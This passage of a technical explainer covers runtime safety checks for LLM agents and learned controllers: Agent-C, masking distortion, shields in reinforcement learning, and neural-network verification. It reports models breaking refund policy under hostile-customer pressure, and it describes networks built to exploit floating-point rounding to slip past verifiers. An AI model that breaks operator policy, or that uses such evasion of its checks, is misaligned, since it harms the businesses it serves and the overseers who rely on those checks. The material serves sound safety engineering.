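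The formula fixes the past events in the trace but not the future ones, so "sat" means that some continuation of the trace would obey the rules. If the agent looks up an order before identifying the customer, no later call can fix the violation, and the solver returns "unsat". If a rule requires every opened file to be closed later, opening a file passes because the agent could still close it. If the agent then stops without closing it, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. The check also doesn't cover whether the model will ever write the required call or whether the tool will succeed, so the agent may still be unable to complete a passing trace within the rules.

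Steps 1 and 2 need the model's probabilities for every token at every step. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but commercial providers do not expose them for the full vocabulary. With a closed model, Agent-C therefore has to wait for the whole call, check it, and resend the entire prompt if the call fails. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the open model Qwen3-8B. On retail tasks, whole-call resampling discarded an average of 257 tokens per agent run, compared with 18 for backtracking, and its task success rate was 36.5%, compared with 42.1%. Conformance was 100% with both methods. The guarantee comes from checking the complete call, while intervening during generation reduces the number of tokens discarded before a call passes.

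The main tests used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and 34 additional tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, two leading models of 2025 conformed as follows:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, hostile customer (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, hostile customer (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |
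| All tasks together | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, every figure in the table became 100%. As with Soteria, this follows largely from the design. The comparison is still informative because the unguarded models had the same policy in their instructions. In one task, a customer insists that a refund go to PayPal instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the payment without a guard, but with Agent-C it declined and passed the case to a human.

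Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C raised utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed without a violation, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower figures, 66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because they match the average of the paper's retail and airline results weighted by number of tasks. The gain is three or four points in either version. Both models still failed more than half of the airline tasks with Agent-C. On those tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B had slightly higher utility with the rival monitor AgentSpec than with Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

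### How masking changes the odds

A mask guarantees that the output is permitted, but the output can still be wrong. Suppose a field called `decision` may contain only "refund" or "escalate". Without a mask, the model would write "refuse" with probability 0.69, "escalate" with 0.30 and "refund" with 0.01. It would write "refuse" as the tokens `ref` and `use`, and "refund" as `ref` and `und`.

At the first step, `ref` has a probability of 0.70, and the mask allows it because "refund" starts with `ref`. At the second step, the mask removes `use`, leaving only `und`. The agent therefore grants a refund 70% of the time, although "refund" was the least likely of the three answers. If the two permitted answers had kept their original proportions, "refund" would have had a probability of 0.01/0.31, or about 3%.

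*AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal in those terms: the ratio between any two permitted outputs should be the same as in the unconstrained model. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, work out what this requires at each step. The correct weight of a token t after a prefix s is

P(t | s) × c(st)

where c(st) is the probability that the model, continuing freely from there, would end in a permitted output. For `ref`, c is 0.01/0.70, or 1/70, and for "escalate" it is 1. The weights are then 0.01 and 0.30, as they should be. Masking in effect replaces c by 1 wherever any permitted completion exists. The exact value is out of reach for real models, because it depends on every possible continuation.

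Park and colleagues also measured the effect on Mixtral, which ended a binary string in 1 about 90% of the time when instructed to. They then imposed a grammar that permits 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0 it had to finish 00000. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion can build up over a long output, because it grows with each step where the model had given the permitted tokens little probability.

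None of this breaks the formal rule. But a check on the finished output would have blocked and recorded "refuse", whereas the mask turns it into a refund that looks like the model's own decision. Adding "refuse" to the permitted values would fix this case, and a designer should always leave the model a way to decline.

The simplest general remedy is rejection sampling, which generates whole outputs without a mask and discards the forbidden ones. The proportions come out exactly right, but 69% of the attempts in the example are discarded, and nearly all of them would be with long outputs and a narrow grammar.

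Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, estimates c from earlier attempts. When it first produces "refund", it records how much probability the mask removed on the way, then lowers the weight of `ref` for the next attempt. The proportions are correct in the limit, but progress is uneven. Out of 2,000 samples on one string-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and plain masking produced 12. On another problem, ASAp produced 69 and plain masking 363. A method that improves over thousands of samples is of little use to an agent that has to make one decision. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) allows some distortion to reduce computation.

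In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) move the work to before deployment with SHIM, a system that trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to estimate c from the parser's state and the candidate token. On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, SHIM brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the target than masking did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. SHIM's faster version took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single output and SHIM took three to four seconds.

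SHIM's correction is still an estimate, and plain masking came closer to the target than SHIM did on the one SQL query that joined two tables. SHIM also needs new training for each grammar and language model. Because it relies on a parser's state, it would not apply directly to solver constraints such as the gift-card sum, where the allowed continuations depend on the amounts.

### Checking the reasoning before the answer

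Many models write out long reasoning before they answer or call a tool. A grammar can do little to constrain this text, but a mistake in it often determines the answer or call. *interwhen*, whose Lean-verified rule checks came up earlier, also checks the reasoning as the model writes it.

At natural breaks, such as a blank line or the words "But wait", the system starts a second run of the same model on the text so far, with a separate prompt to extract the values that the rules need. In a maze puzzle, these are the moves made so far. Ordinary code or a solver then checks the values and returns true, false, or unknown if a value is still missing. Meanwhile the main run continues, so checking adds almost no delay when the reasoning is correct, but tool calls that change records have to wait for the result. If a check fails, the system deletes everything after the break, adds an explanation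 of the error, and resumes from there. After five corrections it stops and outputs "No solution".

On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, run without a simulated customer, this raised Qwen3-30B's completion rate from 32% to 87%. The guarantee is weaker than Agent-C's because a language model supplies the values from free text. Reasoning often includes moves that the model considers and then drops. The check may reject sound reasoning if the second run reports a dropped move as one actually made, and it can miss an error if the second run leaves out a real move.

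## How does a shield keep a learned controller safe over time?

When a checker blocks a refund, the money stays where it is and the agent can try again. But a car keeps moving even when the checker blocks an action, so at least one of the remaining actions has to be safe, and taking it has to leave the car with another safe action at the next step.

Suppose a neural controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary truck. Every 0.1 seconds it chooses an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and 2 m/s² (full throttle). The only rule is that the car must not hit the truck.

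A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the car first accelerates for one step, it covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs another 40.80 metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the truck is at least 42.81 metres away.

If the truck is instead 42 metres ahead and the car accelerates, the car will be 39.99 metres from the truck at the next decision. It will have broken no rule, so a check that covers only the next state permits the acceleration. But even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the truck at 2.9 m/s. If the controller keeps accelerating, the same check first blocks it when the car is 0.39 metres from the truck and moving at 23.8 m/s.

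Looking a fixed number of steps ahead would not solve this in general, because a faster car needs more steps to stop. A shield instead tests whether the car could still stop after the proposed step. With d for the distance to the truck, a for the proposed acceleration and T for the length of a step, the condition is:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ d

This one inequality covers the whole future, because a car that can still stop can always choose to.

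### Safety as a game against the environment

Most systems have no textbook formula for the point of no return, so a program has to compute it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. Bloem and others had already proposed shields for systems in general. The 2017 method protects the controller during and after learning, and the paper tests it on several learning tasks.

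Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The controller should learn to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rules and a rough model of the tank into a game between the environment and the system. At each turn, the environment picks any water level the model allows, and the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.

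To find this region, the program starts with every state that breaks no rule. It removes each state in which the environment can force the system out of the set on the next turn, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. For the top of the tank, the steps are:

1. At 98 litres, with a valve that must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100. The program removes this state.
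2. At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the level could reach 98 and lead to the state just removed. The program removes this one too.
3. At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it could lead to the state removed in step 2, but leaving it closed does not. The state stays in the winning region, and the shield forbids opening the valve there.

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it stops inflow for three seconds. The game has 602 states.

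A shield can act before the controller chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, much as a mask limits the tokens a language model can write. It can also act after the choice, replacing the action only if it is unsafe. The second design also works with a controller that was trained without a shield. In either design, the controller can come to rely on the shield during training. If it receives the normal reward whenever the shield corrects it, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training.

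They prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that no sequence of permitted actions breaks a rule. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, a property called minimal interference. Both results depend on the model. If the real tank filled at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. A shield built from a model that allowed for 3 litres per second would prevent this, but it would also forbid opening the valve at lower levels.

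### Proving a model of the controller safe

A game of this kind needs a finite number of states, but speed and distance vary continuously. Dividing them into small cells loses precision, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. A theorem prover doesn't need cells because it works directly with the formulas.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this approach with a train that must stop before a fixed point, which is the same problem as the car and the truck. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine digital decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has the form:

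Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Init describes the starting conditions, Ctrl describes the controller's options, and Plant describes the physics until the next decision. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, it stays safe however many times the controller acts.

Ctrl permits braking at any time and acceleration whenever the inequality above holds, but deliberately does not specify which to choose. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within these options, so nobody has to analyse the neural network.

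The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. For the car, the invariant is d ≥ v²/2b, which means there is still room to stop. Full braking reduces the distance to the truck and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. When the car accelerates, the inequality guarantees that the invariant holds at the end of the step. Since the invariant also implies that the car has not hit the truck, the car is safe after any number of steps.

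ModelPlex, a tool in the KeYmaera X toolchain, turns the proved model into a monitor, a small program that checks whether the model permits a proposed action in the current state. If it does not, a fallback controller takes over. For the car, the monitor evaluates one inequality and the fallback is full braking. Engineers use the term "simplex architecture" for this older arrangement, in which a dependable controller backs up an undependable one.

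The proof assumes that the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 3, and the car would need 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A second runtime test can detect the difference by comparing measurements with the model. If full braking should reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s in one step but reduces it by only 0.3, the model no longer describes the car. Switching to the fallback is still the best response, but the proof no longer applies. If the test fails when the car is doing 20 m/s and the truck is 45 metres away, the car hits the truck at about 11 m/s despite full braking. The model therefore has to include a margin for bad conditions from the start.

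### Finding a safe value among infinitely many

A real controller can choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². When the shield rejects a value, an SMT solver can find a replacement by treating the acceleration as an unknown.

With the car at 20 m/s and the truck 42.5 metres away, the condition on the acceleration a becomes:

42 + 0.405a + 0.001a² ≤ 42.5, with −5 ≤ a ≤ 2

The problem is decidable because a is a real number. If the controller proposes 2, the condition fails, and the solver could return −5, which is safe but would throw the passengers forward. To stay closer to the controller's choice, the shield can add a lower bound on a to the query. The solver returns "sat" for a ≥ 1.2 and "unsat" for a ≥ 1.3, so the highest safe value lies between them, at about 1.23.

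Feng and colleagues point out that a solver can always compute a fallback action for models of this type, provided a safe action has been proved to exist. ModelPlex instead has the engineer write the fallback explicitly, for speed. This takes little extra work, since proving that a safe action always exists usually requires identifying one anyway.

### Adaptive shields

If the engineer allows for bad conditions by assuming brakes of 3 m/s², the car must always leave room for the longer stop, even on a dry road. The shields of Feng and colleagues start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in.

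Suppose the car measures its own braking rate, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The shield needs a lower bound that is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million. For the average of n measurements, that bound is:

average − 4.75 × 0.5/√n

A single braking measurement of 5 m/s² supports a lower bound of only 2.6 m/s², which means a stopping distance of 76 metres. If 100 measurements average 5 m/s², the bound rises to 4.76 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 42 metres.

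Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. A learned component may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but the system hides the measured values from it. Otherwise, the component could select readings that happened to be high and make the brakes look stronger than they are. For the same reason, the system does not reuse a measurement for a later decision.

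Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: a train had to carry goods over a hill, another train had to cope with unfamiliar tracks, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft had to avoid an intruder. The table gives averages, where return is the total reward and the fixed shield is the same shield without the updates.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
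|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks and precise sensors | 102.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensors | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot and bridge | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The simulated worlds matched the models in the proofs, so this result confirms the theory but does not measure how often a real train would depart from its model. The adaptive shield reduced reward only slightly in most tasks, while the fixed one reduced it much more and kept the robot from learning to cross the river.

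Shielding added at most 15% to the running time during training. Of the 32 statements to prove, 27 needed no help or only a trivial hint. An experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### When no safe action is left

If the truck is 39 metres ahead when the car comes round a bend at 20 m/s, the solver returns "unsat" for every acceleration. Full braking leads to a collision at about 3 m/s, and any other acceleration leads to a faster one.

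*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a programming library that has a default for such states. It computes the risk of each action, meaning the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. When no action is below the permitted risk, TempestPy offers the actions with the lowest risk. This helps when the risks differ, but in the car's case every action has a risk of 100%, so braking and accelerating count as equally bad. The designer therefore needs to rank collisions by severity or specify full braking as the fallback. The designer can supply a fallback function when TempestPy replaces actions after the controller has chosen.

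The rules can also conflict with one another. A specification is unrealisable if no controller can satisfy it in every environment that its assumptions allow. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could set off an explosion. The specification is realisable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a rule.

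Their system repairs the specification while the controller is in use:

1. A monitor compares events with the assumptions. When high water and methane occur together, it pauses the controller.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. A synthesis program tests whether any controller could satisfy the rules under the weaker assumption. If none could, it returns a strategy by which the environment would force a violation.
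4. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the rules until a controller exists, and the synthesis program builds a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping in high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, then tested them where it could fail. A fixed shield that enforced both rules and allowed any action when they conflicted had a success rate of 100% in training and 0% in the test. The adaptive shield reached 100% in both and earned nearly the same reward.

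Success here means obeying the repaired rules, so it includes times when the pump is off even though the water is high. A repair that kept the pump running in methane would also have made the specification realisable. Logic can show that one of the rules must be relaxed, but an engineer should decide in advance which one.

The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. In the test version, oxygen fell twice as fast once it dropped below a threshold. The fixed shield failed in every run because its winning region came from the old oxygen model. The adaptive shield always kept the submarine supplied by giving up some goals, such as reaching divers at depths from which the submarine could no longer return. A game can be paused while a program rewrites the rules, which isn't possible for a car moving at 20 m/s. Georgescu and colleagues also warn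 that repairs can become slow for large specifications.

Some goals in these examples are liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, such as clearing the water. The repaired shield keeps such goals achievable but does not make the controller pursue them. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that do this by shifting the controller's probabilities towards actions that make progress towards these goals. An adjustable setting determines how strongly they do so. These shields can also adapt when an actuator fails.

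### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. If the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the shield forbids almost all driving. A more useful rule might allow a collision probability of at most 1% per journey.

A shield that limits only the risk of each action can still let the risk build up over time. Suppose it permits actions with a risk of up to 5%, and the controller repeatedly chooses one that causes a crash 5% of the time. The shield allows every choice, but after 20 of them the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. TempestPy's threshold also applies to single actions, so it does not by itself limit the risk of a whole run.

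Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully solve the problem by watching and correcting a controller's choices. Their short proof can be illustrated with a car that chance sends left or right at a fork with equal probability. Each branch has a safe lane and a lane where a crash is certain, and the rule allows a crash probability of up to 50%.

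A controller that uses the dangerous lane only on the left, or only on the right, has a risk of exactly 50%, so it satisfies the rule. A controller that uses it on both sides always crashes. To stop that controller, the shield must block the dangerous lane on at least one side, because it observes only the branch the car takes. It then also interferes with a controller that satisfies the rule.

Heck and colleagues therefore examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the controller would behave as badly as possible on every branch not taken. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests the shield was no more permissive than a classical one. An optimistic shield assumes the best possible behavior on those branches. It gives a weaker guarantee, and in the tests it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

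A saturated shield fixes in advance which risky choices it allows, for example by allowing the dangerous lane only on the left. It keeps the risk within the limit, and making it any more permissive would break that guarantee. Heck and colleagues use logs of earlier decisions to build a shield that approaches this ideal step by step. Their shield is safe at every stage and blocks less as the logs grow, but it may need very large logs.

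*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) takes another approach and divides the total permitted risk among the decisions. For example, a limit of 1% over 1,000 decisions could become 0.001% per decision. The shield permits an action if the risk would stay below that amount with a backup controller, trained only to avoid violations, taking over immediately afterwards.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows all the probabilities, the limit holds from the first training step. If the system estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical, and if it learns without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged. For the version that uses large neural networks, the guarantee requires a well-calibrated learned model, and Goodall and Belardinelli report fewer violations, but not zero.

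### Risk budgets under uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use a risk budget, but the controller can divide it unevenly among the things that might happen next. Suppose the remaining budget is 1%, and an action leads to a dry road with probability 0.9 and an icy one with probability 0.1. The controller could assign a budget of 0.5% to the dry road and 5.5% to the icy one, because the average is still 1%:

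0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

The shield permits any division whose average stays within the current budget, as long as each budget is large enough to keep safe driving possible in that state. At the fork, the controller could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right. It could then use the dangerous lane on the left but not on the right.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that their shield permits every safe controller and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the controller must now specify before the fork how it will divide the risk, and the shields in that proof never receive this information.

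The method also works when the probabilities aren't known exactly. If test drives show that the chance of skidding on ice is between 0.2% and 0.6%, the shield uses whichever value in that range is worst for safety. More test drives narrow the range, which lets the shield permit more actions. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, these shields kept to the required threshold, while existing shields that used a single best estimate of each probability could violate it.

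The resulting guarantee combines a limit on the risk with a level of confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. With a 1% limit and 99% confidence, the overall probability of a violation could still be almost 2%, assuming conditions on the roads are the same as during the test drives.

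## Can the neural network itself be verified at run time?

A shield treats the network as a black box and tests each action it proposes. If someone could prove that the network never proposes a dangerous action, the shield would have nothing to correct. Such proofs exist for some networks, because a trained network can be written as a formula that a solver can check.

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). The weighted sum is linear, so it goes into the formula unchanged. The ReLU's output h needs an "or":

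(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once the solver has picked a case for every unit, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve.

### A two-unit network by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets a car's acceleration. Its input x is the desired speed minus the actual speed, between −4 and 4 m/s, and its output y is the acceleration in m/s²:

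h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y never exceeds 2. As with the refund rule, the solver looks for a violation, so it takes the network's formula, the input range and the negated claim, y > 2. Two units give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −4 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 2 | x |
| active | active | 2 to 4 | x − (x − 2) = 2 |
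| inactive | active | none, since x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2 conflict | none |

No case allows y > 2, so the solver returns "unsat" and the bound holds for every input in the range. Testing inputs one at a time cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many of them.

The stricter claim that y never exceeds 1.5 is false. In the second row, the solver can return any x above 1.5 and up to 2, such as 1.8. Running the network on 1.8 gives h₁ = 1.8, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.8, which confirms the counterexample.

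### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that checking such a network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can therefore compute an "or", and a network of them can encode a whole SAT problem. A verifier that was always fast would solve every SAT problem fast, and nobody knows how to do that. The problem is still decidable, since the cases are finite in number.

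Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats each ReLU unit's input z and output h as separate variables that may temporarily violate h = max(0, z), and repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases, active and inactive, only after five repairs to that unit. Each split narrows the possible values of other variables, and after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the others often had only one possible state left.

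Katz and colleagues tried verifying 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 MB and were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each has 300 ReLU units that can be either active or inactive, which gives about 10⁹⁰ cases. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

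The general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of eight simple queries about these networks within four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. It also proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Those proofs took an average of 5 or 11 minutes per network, depending on the situation. A property about distant, slower intruders took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks, and Reluplex reached no answer on the other four. In another case, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input where a network's advice differed from the lookup table's, a fault that simulations had also shown.

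### Bounds first, cases later

Newer verifiers avoid much of the splitting by computing bounds on what each unit can output. The simplest way is to pass intervals through the network. In the car's network, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4 − 0 = 4. This bound is correct but loose, because no single x makes h₁ equal to 4 and h₂ equal to 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection to x by using straight lines as bounds. The graph of h₁ lies on or below the line that joins its end points, so h₁ ≤ (x + 4)/2. The graph of h₂ lies on or above every line α(x − 2) with α between 0 and 1. With α = ½:

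y ≤ (x + 4)/2 − (x − 2)/2 = 3

The verifier searches for the best α, and here no other value gives a lower bound. But 3 is still not 2, so the verifier splits one unit, h₂, and computes the bounds again in each branch:

- If x ≤ 2, then h₂ = 0. The line above h₁ now joins the points at x = −4 and x = 2, so y ≤ (x + 4)/3 ≤ 2.
- If x ≥ 2, both units are active and y = x − (x − 2) = 2.

This proof needed two branches instead of four. The method, called branch and bound, discards a branch once its bounds prove the claim and splits the others further. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many branches at once.

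### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs network verifiers on the same problems and on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on the 3,373 queries of the main track. A tool solves a query if it proves the claim or finds a counterexample within the time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound and solved 3,164 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

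Many of the queries concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if the label stays the same whenever each coordinate changes by at most δ. For an image, this means small changes to the pixels can't change the label. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
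| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most units in one state. Even small transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks.

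Another tool, ACT, claimed a proof for all 200 transformer queries. But the people who set those queries had removed any with easily found counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there. On other query sets, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

The shares in the table are not rates for ordinary inputs either, because the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets also exclude queries that a basic method could prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a test that is a better guide, with 10,000 images for each of six classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN left 5% of the queries undecided, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

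### Which checks fit into the time available

The car in the previous section chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. PyRAT, one of three tools that solved every ACAS Xu query, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of the first 46 proofs in the published list, apparently not counting start-up. Running a verifier on this kind of query in every control cycle is therefore too slow, even for a network with 13,000 parameters.

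Engineers don't need to verify the network at run time. A proof over a range of inputs covers every input in that range, so they can run the verifier before deployment. In flight, the system only has to test whether the current measurements fall inside a proved range, which takes a few comparisons.

One set in the competition, cersyve, extends this idea to the whole control loop. It combines a model of the machine, its controller and a learned safety certificate into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier checks whether every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety rules and leads only to other states marked safe. This is the same kind of invariant that kept the car behind the truck, but a network replaces the stopping-distance formula. Three tools solved all 12 queries, and half of the answers were counterexamples.

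A local robustness check is better suited to run time, because it concerns an input that has only just arrived. It is also faster when the range δ around that input is small. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. If the shop's fraud network had a few thousand parameters, a refund could easily wait a couple of seconds while a verifier checked whether changing the amount by a few cents would change the network's decision. If the verifier ran out of time, a person could review the request.

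A system with less time can compute the bounds once and skip the splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, does this after a quick search for counterexamples. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but on a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters it found 120 of the 121 proofs that α,β-CROWN did. Whether the faster check is good enough therefore depends heavily on the network, and engineers can measure this in advance.

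Rejecting every answer that can't be proved robust would also block many correct ones. One of the six provably robust classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness only for correctly labelled images that made up 66.0% of the test set, even when changes were limited to 2/255 of the brightness range. The check would therefore have rejected about a fifth of the correct labels. A label that passes may still be wrong, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every nearby image.

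This kind of verification is not feasible for language models. Qwen3-8B, the model in one of the Agent-C experiments, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the table, and it runs once for every token it generates. The query is also hard to state, because a verifier needs a range of numerical inputs, and "every way a customer might ask for a refund" is not a numerical range.

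The safeNLP set shows the limits of one workaround. A language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, and a small network then labels the points, for example as a question about whether the chatbot is human. The verifier checks whether every point in the smallest box around the paraphrases gets the right label. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence that anyone could write. Even when a box is proved safe, the proof covers only the small network, and the language model could still place an unusual paraphrase outside the box.

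### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most of these proofs are about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The order of operations then matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Because of rounding, two chips that add the same weighted values in a different order can give different outputs for the same input. The verifier's own calculations also have rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and limited the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

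In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited the gap against two verifiers, finding inputs that violated properties the verifiers had supposedly proved. Their violations started from synthetic inputs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors and still miss those of the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. They also argue that a guarantee for the deployed network is much harder to compute than one for its idealised version.

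How much rounding errors matter depends on where the network came from. In a network trained in good faith, they are usually tiny, and proving a slightly stricter limit than required gives some protection. For example, if the car's acceleration must never exceed 2 m/s², engineers can prove that it stays below 1.9. This margin helps little if the supplier deliberately designed the network so that a rounding difference changes its behaviour.

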